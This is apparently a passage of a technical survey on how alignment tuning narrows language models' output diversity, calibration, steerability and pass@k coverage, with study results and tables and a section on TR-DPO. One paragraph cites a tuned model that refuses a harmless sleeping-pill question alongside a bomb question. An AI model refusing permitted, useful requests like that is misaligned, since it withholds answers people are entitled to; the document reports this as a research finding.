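SFT works by reducing the divergence on the right. With enough data and a good fit, the model's variety must therefore approach that of its examples, whether it started above or below. Varied examples lead to a varied model, and examples from two similar teachers lead to a model about as narrow as the teachers. (For long answers the bound is of little practical use, because the divergence easily exceeds 1 while the difference between two probabilities cannot.)

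The paper tested this with four small models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer to a survey question. For three of the models before fine-tuning, two answers to the same prompt matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real respondents in the same group. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's match rate was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could increase repetition, though. The model that started closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey before it fell back.

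On a collection of Python solutions written by people, two of the models started out more varied than the human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning brought all four closer to the human level. All four were already instruction-tuned, so the results show that SFT on human data can correct a tuned model's variety, but not how much variety the models had lost since pretraining.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) varied the data more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two base models on one kind of material, such as Reddit posts, and tested them on another, such as news articles. One way to adapt a model to the new material is pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model answers the new prompts and training treats its answers as the preferred ones. Llama 3.1 8B trained by SFT on human-written news summaries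 beat the reference summaries in 55% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-5-nano. It won 83% when trained on the larger model's summaries instead. The preference method mattered less, since DPO and three alternatives all won between 78% and 83% with the same synthetic data.

The paper reports that pseudo-labelling also caused mode collapse, and describes this as a trade-off between performing well on new material and keeping variety. This fits the explanation that variety is lost because the teacher data is narrow.

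### What the Olmo 3 comparison cannot separate

Karouzos and colleagues write that the loss "co-varies" with data composition. This caution is appropriate because Think and Instruct differ not only in the number of teachers but also in their prompts, whether the examples include reasoning, their preference data and their starting points. Retraining any collapsed model on different data might also restore some variety, regardless of how many teachers wrote that data.

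The difference at the DPO stage has the same problem. The paper attributes it to Think having little variety left to lose by then. But DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining variety and only about 10% of Think's, so the smaller amount Think had left does not fully explain the gap. Instruct's preference data also included extra conversations and pairs rated by GPT models. A cleaner test would train one base model several times on the same prompts and number of examples, changing only how many teachers wrote the answers. The paper leaves such tests to future work.

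Karouzos and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that Think's answers are alike because the model reasons before it answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the model answer directly, and concluded that this recovered no variety on any task. Their measurements support this conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, variety was 0.353 for the base model, 0.161 for Think and 0.323 for Think without reasoning, so most of the loss disappeared. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles showed a smaller recovery.

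Switching off reasoning is a poor way to restore variety. It made Think's summaries more varied but much worse. Their win rate against human-written summaries fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on news articles, so some of the regained variety may be a greater variety of mistakes. On the other twelve tasks, removing the reasoning never raised the final model's variety by more than 0.05, and accuracy in mathematics and code fell sharply.

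### Earlier evidence against preference training

An influential earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), found that RLHF reduced variety more than SFT did. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the study found the reduction in summarisation, both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts, but found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

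The Olmo 3 results are compatible with this. Comparing an RLHF model with an SFT model measures the effect of preference training but misses any variety that both models had already lost. Instruct also shows a similar pattern across tasks. DPO reduced its variety by 19 to 53 points on the three summarisation tasks, but by only 5 and 15 points on the two instruction-following tasks. The two studies used different preference methods, so the resemblance is suggestive at most.

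Preference training with DPO can still remove a large part of the variety when the SFT model has plenty left. Both Olmo 3 lines ended at about the same level of variety, though they reached it by different routes. Karouzos and colleagues infer that broader SFT data may delay the loss without changing the final level, and that raising that level would require changing the objective.

### Preferences the base model already had

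In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the similarity back further, to pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Tülu 3 and two sizes of Olmo 3. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little.

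This comparison didn't include the base models, so it doesn't show whether SFT created the similarity or exposed it. To find out, Fortier and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instruction examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. They then asked for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model had a clear favourite for every topic except hope. For time, it was usually a river. The model could not have copied these favourites from its metaphor training examples, so Fortier and colleagues attribute them to pretraining.

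Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers when it was already the model's most common one for that topic, but in 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. Metaphors based on food had no effect. After one training example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a convergent pattern but not introduce one. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce a pattern, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when only five to seven of about a thousand examples contained it. In a dataset with millions of answers from two teachers, an image or structure that one teacher uses often could easily appear thousands of times. The way they chose the final version of each model may also have affected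 the results. They kept the version whose answers a reward model rated highest, and that reward model may give conventional writing higher scores.

The experiments show that a base model can learn to give narrow answers without narrow examples. Teaching it the expected format can be enough to bring out a strong preference. Fortier and colleagues also report that base models converge on preferred answers under certain prompts, without further training. These results are compatible with the variety measured in the Olmo 3 base model. A base model may continue a bare request as a forum thread, a list or a web page, and much of its variety may come from these different kinds of text. Once a prompt or SFT has fixed the kind of text, the answers can vary much less.

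### Removing poor answers and merging good ones

If part of the base model's variety is of that kind, losing it may not harm the user. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) make the fullest case for this objection in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that most of the apparent fall in variety comes from two useful changes: the tuned model stops giving poor answers, and it combines the content of several good ones.

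Their title refers to two ways a model can reflect a range of views. Under distributional pluralism, different samples express different views, so one answer might be "yes" and the next "no". Under Overton pluralism, a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.) A model that moves from distributional to Overton pluralism will score lower on every measure that compares answers with each other, even if it still presents all the same views.

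Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 short questions about disputed subjects and 50 open-ended requests. They sampled five answers to each.

| | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Word overlap between answers | Relative length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed questions, base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Disputed questions, tuned | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended requests, base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 1 |
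| Open-ended requests, tuned | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.7 |

They then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. For each pair of answers to the open-ended requests, GPT-4 judged how fully the tuned answer covered the base answer's content and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Most base answers with content missing from the tuned answer were unhelpful. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 also classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took one side, while the tuned model was much more likely to present both and did so more consistently across samples.

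This is good evidence for questions whose answers fit together in one reply. It applies less well to fiction, since a model cannot merge five plots into one story and keep all five. Even for questions, briefly mentioning a view is not the same as arguing for it, and a user who asks again for a fresh perspective will get the same overview.

The base model in this test also gave few good answers that tuning could remove. Llama 2 7B is small, and with a bare prompt its average helpfulness on the disputed questions was only 2.21. Lake and colleagues partly addressed this by adding three worked examples to the prompt, which raised helpfulness to 4.00 without any training. The tuned model's answers also covered most of these better answers. The examples increased the overlap between the base model's own answers too, from 0.17 to 0.23 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended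 requests. This fits the view that some convergence comes from putting a base model in the role of an assistant, although longer answers also tend to share more words.

Merging doesn't explain every case of similar answers. On the disputed questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote less than a quarter as much as Llama 2 Chat, but its answers overlapped more, at 0.45. The comparison did not include its base model, so how much variety it lost is unknown.

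### Narrowing among correct answers

On tasks where a program can check the answers, it is possible to test the first half of the objection directly. Karouzos and colleagues calculate variety twice, once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over only the correct ones ($D_c$). If tuning only removed errors, $D_a$ would fall and $D_c$ would stay the same. The share of the fall that remains after excluding errors is:

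$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The table applies this formula to the paper's average scores for the base model and the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MBPP is a set of basic Python problems.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share remaining |
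| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares of real narrowing than the averages give, at 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Calculating the share for each prompt before averaging could explain some of the differences. The gap is widest for MBPP, where the averages attribute 62% of the fall to real narrowing and 38% to fewer errors, so the paper may have swapped the two figures. Think's averages give a similar share of real narrowing for MBPP, 65%. In both sets of results, the share is highest on IFEval,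 where nearly all the loss is real narrowing, and lowest on HumanEval, where almost none is.

The HumanEval figure is based on very little data, however. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts, and a problem counts only if at least two answers are correct. Instruct solved nearly all 164, so the base model's solutions to a few problems are being compared with Instruct's solutions to almost the whole set. The imbalance is smaller on MATH-Geometry, where the base model solved 50% of the problems at least once and Instruct solved 63%. If easier problems have more uniform solutions, the calculation makes the base model look less varied than it was and underestimates the narrowing.

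Lee and colleagues found that embedding distance is a poor guide to whether two mathematical solutions use different methods. Code allows a better check. Karouzos and colleagues compared correct programs by their syntax trees, which represent structure without formatting. On MBPP, the programs did become more alike in structure, with the average distance falling from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval they changed little, with an average distance of 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think.

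Losing variety among correct answers can be a practical drawback even when each answer is good. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent result, which works best when the samples don't all make the same mistake. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare two models of similar accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, RL-Zero-Math and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. RL-Zero-Math had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The two models differ in other ways too, but the pattern held across the mathematics tasks.

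These results don't settle the second half of the objection, about merging. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, one of its largest losses. PRISM has no answer key, so this loss can't be split between errors and real narrowing. An assistant that fairly summarises four positions every time and one that always argues for the same position would both produce a large fall in these scores. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which perspectives disappeared. Classifying the positions in each answer, as Lake and colleagues did for Llama 2, would help distinguish the two cases at each stage of Olmo 3's training.

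## Which useful base-model behaviours weaken

Alignment tuning can weaken abilities as well as variety. Ouyang and colleagues found losses in reading comprehension and translation. Later experiments found that tuned models are worse at choosing at random, and that further training can make a model worse at adopting an unfamiliar viewpoint or at solving hard problems when allowed many attempts. Some of these experiments start from an SFT model or a finished assistant instead of a base model, so they measure the loss from one more round of training, not the total loss since pretraining.

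### Intended changes

Tuning is meant to change some of the base model's behaviour. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that explains how to make a bomb and how to take sleeping pills before tuning, but refuses to answer either question afterwards. Developers want it to refuse the bomb question, but refusing the sleeping pill question takes away a useful answer.

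A change in the views a model expresses can also be intentional. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model's default (how it answers when nobody specifies a perspective) from its steerability (how well it adopts a perspective on request). Developers may want a narrower default, but they rarely want the model to lose its steerability. For example, an assistant can suggest a recipe with meat by default, as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan.

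### Random choice and originality

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three of the four came from Tülu 3 (an SFT model, a DPO model and the final model), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning probably amplified an existing preference.

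When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models spread their answers more evenly by avoiding repeats, and three of the four larger ones beat the base model on the same measure. Ten fair draws contain about three repeats on average, and the base models' most common count was also three. Every tuned model's most common count was zero, which occurs in only about one in 650 sets of ten fair draws.

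The models then played two games against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always countered their most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
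| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though well below random play. The tuned models' weaker play matters less in practice than it appears from the table, because an ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities and a model with access to a random number generator doesn't need to be random itself. West and Potts add that weaker play may be good for safety, since unpredictable strategies are useful in competitive and deceptive settings.

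In their last test, people compared four-line poems by the larger base model, the final Tülu model and Llama-Instruct. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics, and people compared them separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one and the most pleasant on none. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34), so training on preferences does little to reward originality.

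The study covered only four topics, and a contest is decided by a model's best poem instead of its typical one. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. The base model may suit a writer who wants one striking idea and will discard the rest, but not someone who needs a good poem on the first try.

### Calibrated confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 60% probability are right 60% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A reward for correct answers creates a different incentive.

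Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart. The answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest, and the reference model gives A and B with those probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With beta at 0.1, the model that maximises the shared objective answers A 92% of the time, although A is right only 60% of the time. With beta at 0.01, it practically always answers A.

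This calculation gives a reason to expect overconfidence but doesn't measure it in a real model. It also concerns only the probabilities with which a model gives its answers. A model could choose A nearly every time and still write that it is 60% sure. The random-number test is a simple case where the correct probability is known to be 1 in 11 for each number, and tuning moved the models further from it.

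### Adopting another perspective

Dierking and colleagues tested steerability by training models towards one side of a disagreement. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six such values. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They tested the models on new questions, including questions about work and family, two subjects they had left out of training.

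Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at choosing the other side when a prompt described that view and told them to follow it. In RLHF and DPO, this ability declined more when the KL penalty was weaker. It lasted longer when the models answered in their own words. Some models that no longer selected the opposing option could still argue for it, until further training weakened that ability too.

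Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were unable or unwilling to follow the instruction by asking them only to identify which option matched a given view. The models usually failed at this too, so refusal accounted for only a small share of the loss. A little further training on identification questions raised both identification and steerability in the Llama models from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice on a very similar task. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the ability hard to use rather than erasing it.

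Ordinary alignment tuning combines many goals and is less one-sided than the training in this experiment. GPT-4.1 mini was also a finished assistant before the experiment began. The results therefore show that training can cause this loss, but not how much of it has occurred in deployed models.

### Solving a problem at least once in many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets the model solve problems that the starting model never could. They compared pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, before and after this training. Their mathematics experiments started from the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

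The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The gap also remained when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's.

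Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't create new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k above the base model's at every number of attempts.

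Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 much further, so keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't necessarily preserve its coverage.

#### Whether the overtaking is real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) questions the statistics behind such comparisons. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang requires evidence, assessed across the whole curve, that the trained model is ahead at some smaller $k$ and behind at some larger one. Of nine public models tested under the same limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. Four of the nine, including that one, were models that Yue and colleagues had used.

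The other losses may still be real, because many of these tests were too small to detect a loss of a few points. The length limit also affects the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one model ran out of space on 30.6% of its answers before training and 12.2% after. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at this limit but did at 32,000 tokens, with statistical support.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they were not strictly base models.

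| Trained model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Change in pass@128 | Supported overtaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL directly tests the argument, made in reply to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning would expand a model's abilities if it ran for longer. The model trained for longer had the largest gain on the first attempt, but the starting model still overtook it somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports improvements from prolonged training of the same starting model with periodic reference resets, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These averages don't show whether the model kept its coverage, since average performance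 can improve while coverage falls.

#### When longer training helps or harms

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that much of the training goes to the wrong problems. The model usually makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of them is correct and the true success rate is also 1 in 8, the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on fewer solutions.

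Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model began solving some problems early in training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Some of these changes could be chance, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts.

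Their intervention is stronger evidence, because training only on problems with no correct answer among the eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, using a teacher model's guidance on problems near or beyond the starting model's limit. The teacher may supply the new solutions, which would fit what Yue and colleagues found with distillation.

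Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, but when it does, the loss can persist even with thousands of attempts per problem. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four ways with GRPO and tested each version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by SFT stayed ahead of it throughout.

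### Losses hidden by an average

A model can win more comparisons overall while giving worse answers to particular prompts, which Zhu and colleagues call negative flips. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT, tuned it further on preferences, and measured how often a judge preferred the SFT model's answer to the tuned model's. The table gives results for two of their four datasets, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

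| Dataset and method | Tuned model better | Tuned model worse | Better with FlipGuard | Worse with FlipGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 56.0% | 24.1% | 55.8% | 20.5% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 50.0% | 32.2% | 44.1% | 28.3% |
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 32.2% | 26.5% | 36.4% | 24.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 35.4% | 39.9% | 45.9% | 31.9% |

In the first row, the tuned model won more than twice as often as it lost, but nearly a quarter of its answers were worse than before. FlipGuard, Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy, adds a second training term whenever it detects a flip. With PPO, a flip is detected when the reward model scores the SFT model's answer higher, and with DPO, when the preferred answer has become less probable than under the SFT model. FlipGuard lowered the share of worse answers in all four rows, but on HH-RLHF with DPO it also lowered the share of better ones. The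 DPO rule is rough because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair even when the model's own answers are improving.

A negative flip can come from chance rather than a lost ability. If the same model answered a prompt twice and the judge never declared a tie, one of the two answers would always lose. Comparing the SFT model with itself would show how many flips come from chance.

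Yang avoids this problem by sampling each prompt many times. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. The difference held in both halves of the sample, so it wasn't luck.

The pattern was similar across a wider set of hard problems. Success rates rose on most of them, often severalfold, but the trained model had no observed successes on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. These problems accounted for the loss of coverage at large $k$. On them, the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

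Yang's explanation is that training sharpens the starting model's distribution as well as rewarding correct answers. Suppose two problems each have one correct solution with a probability of 10%. In the first, the errors are spread over 90 answers with a probability of 1% each, and in the second, one wrong answer has the remaining 90%. Sharpening by squaring every probability and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the correct solution to 53% in the first problem but cuts it to 1.2% in the second. Sharpening can therefore lower the success rate on a problem with one common mistake while raising it on another that started at the same rate.

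### What predicts forgetting

Training on one task can also weaken unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an already tuned model, separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with no KL penalty.

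At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. Their older abilities barely changed, whereas SFT caused substantial losses, most sharply in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured only on prompts from the new task:

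$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)]\big]$$

This is the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link most thoroughly on a small image-classification network. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing, and was then trained only to identify whether a digit was odd or even. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of probabilities solved the task perfectly. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

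An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model. Suppose the network, given an image of a 4, assigns 60% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "7". Reinforcement learning can drop the wrong answer, "7", and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then 0.22. If the SFT examples label every such image "8", the network has to move all its probability to "8", and the divergence is 1.61. Both solutions give only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 finds the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

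Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers used in training. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels to minimise the divergence, SFT on the digits forgot even less than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. SimPO learned from incorrect answers too, but they came from another model, and it behaved like SFT.

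Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two calculation tasks reduced performance on other abilities by more than 53%. Their method cut this loss to less than 5% while keeping most of the gain on the new tasks. In each round, it trains the model towards a blend of the model's current predictions and those of a fixed SFT model.

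This result also complicates the KL explanation. Wang and colleagues prove that, if every round fits its target perfectly, the model eventually makes the same predictions as the SFT model. Its KL divergence on the new task would then equal that of ordinary SFT, so it should forget as much. Either their training stops before that point, or forgetting depends on how the model is trained as well as on its final predictions.

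Low forgetting on other tasks doesn't guarantee good coverage on the task being trained. In Yang's experiment with 4,096 attempts, GRPO fell behind the starting model, but SFT did not. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task should damage others, and they haven't tested the link in the largest models.

They suggest that keeping this divergence small would help models that keep learning after release. This is still a proposal, because their experiments measured what a model remembered after learning one new task, not how easily it learned the next.

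## Moving the reference forward during training

The strength of a KL penalty towards a fixed reference is hard to set. A strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, while a weak one may let it move so far that its answers get worse. A reference reset keeps the penalty but moves the reference to, or towards, the current model. (Elastic Reset instead pulls the model itself back.) Each reset lets the model move further, but the penalty ties it less and less to its starting point.

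### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues apply resets to DPO and call the result Trust Region DPO, or TR-DPO. The name comes from optimisation methods that limit each update to a small region around the current solution. Training runs as follows:

1. Start both the model and the reference from the same SFT model.
2. Take a batch of preference pairs and update the model with the ordinary DPO loss, holding the reference still.
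3. Update the reference. With soft updates, blend a share $\alpha$ of the current model's weights into it after every step. With hard updates, copy the current model into it every $\tau$ steps.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0.8, as in some of the experiments below, keeps the reference about a quarter of a step behind the model on average, so the two are almost identical throughout training. Training takes 3% to 4% longer than ordinary DPO, and the reference has to stay in memory.

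### The curvature argument

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers usually fall during training, so other answers must become more likely, including poor ones that never appear in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that DPO has trouble reversing this once it begins, because its loss becomes flat. Let $s = \beta\,[d(y_l) - d(y_w)]$, where $d(y)$ again compares an answer's log-probability under the model and under the reference. The second derivative of the loss, which describes its curvature, is:

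$$\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s + \sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^\top\big]$$

At the start of training, $s$ is 0, so the factors $\sigma(s)$ and $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ are 0.5 and 0.25. As the model learns to rank a pair correctly, $s$ becomes negative. At $s = -4$, both factors are about 0.018, and the pair has almost no influence. A hard update resets $s$ to 0, which returns both factors to their starting values.

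This explanation is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. The paper notes that a smaller beta also keeps $\sigma(s)$ near one half, so a small beta should protect against overoptimisation too. Yet in its experiments, ordinary DPO overoptimised even at a beta of 0.01. A reset also strengthens the push on both answers in a pair, and the formula does not guarantee that the preferred one will become more likely.

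The toy experiment gives more direct support. A tiny recurrent network chose among nine sequences of moves. It first learned to imitate three of them, then trained on one preference pair made from two of those three. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO shifted some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. TR-DPO, with $\alpha$ at 0.6 or $\tau$ at 8, made those seven less likely and the preferred sequence more likely.

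Gorbatovski and colleagues found similar behavior in a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, which they trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They chose beta values that gave DPO and TR-DPO the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Both the preferred and the rejected texts were more probable under TR-DPO, so less probability had shifted to answers outside the data. TR-DPO also scored higher, which suggests that preventing this shift matters more than making rejected answers unlikely.

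### Results on Llama 3

The main tests used two versions of Llama 3 8B. For the Base version, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, a conversation dataset, then trained it on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For the Instruct version, they started from Meta's finished assistant, which wrote eight answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A ranking model then paired the best answer with the worst. They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and $\tau$ to 32. One pass through the Base data takes about 480 steps, so hard updates replaced the reference 14 times.

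The table gives win rates as percentages, with GPT-4 as judge. The controlled and raw rates come from AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard is a separate benchmark of difficult requests.

| Method | Base, controlled | Base, raw | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, controlled | Instruct, raw | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
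| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 25.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |

On the Base version, hard updates raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.5 points and the raw rate by 10.2, so longer answers can't explain much of the gain. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper with the same set-up, so some other difference in training may account for part of it. Among the TR-DPO runs, the length-controlled rate rose from 17.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 27.3% at $\alpha = 0.8$, so how closely the reference follows the model does make a difference. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$ were the best of the settings tried on this benchmark.

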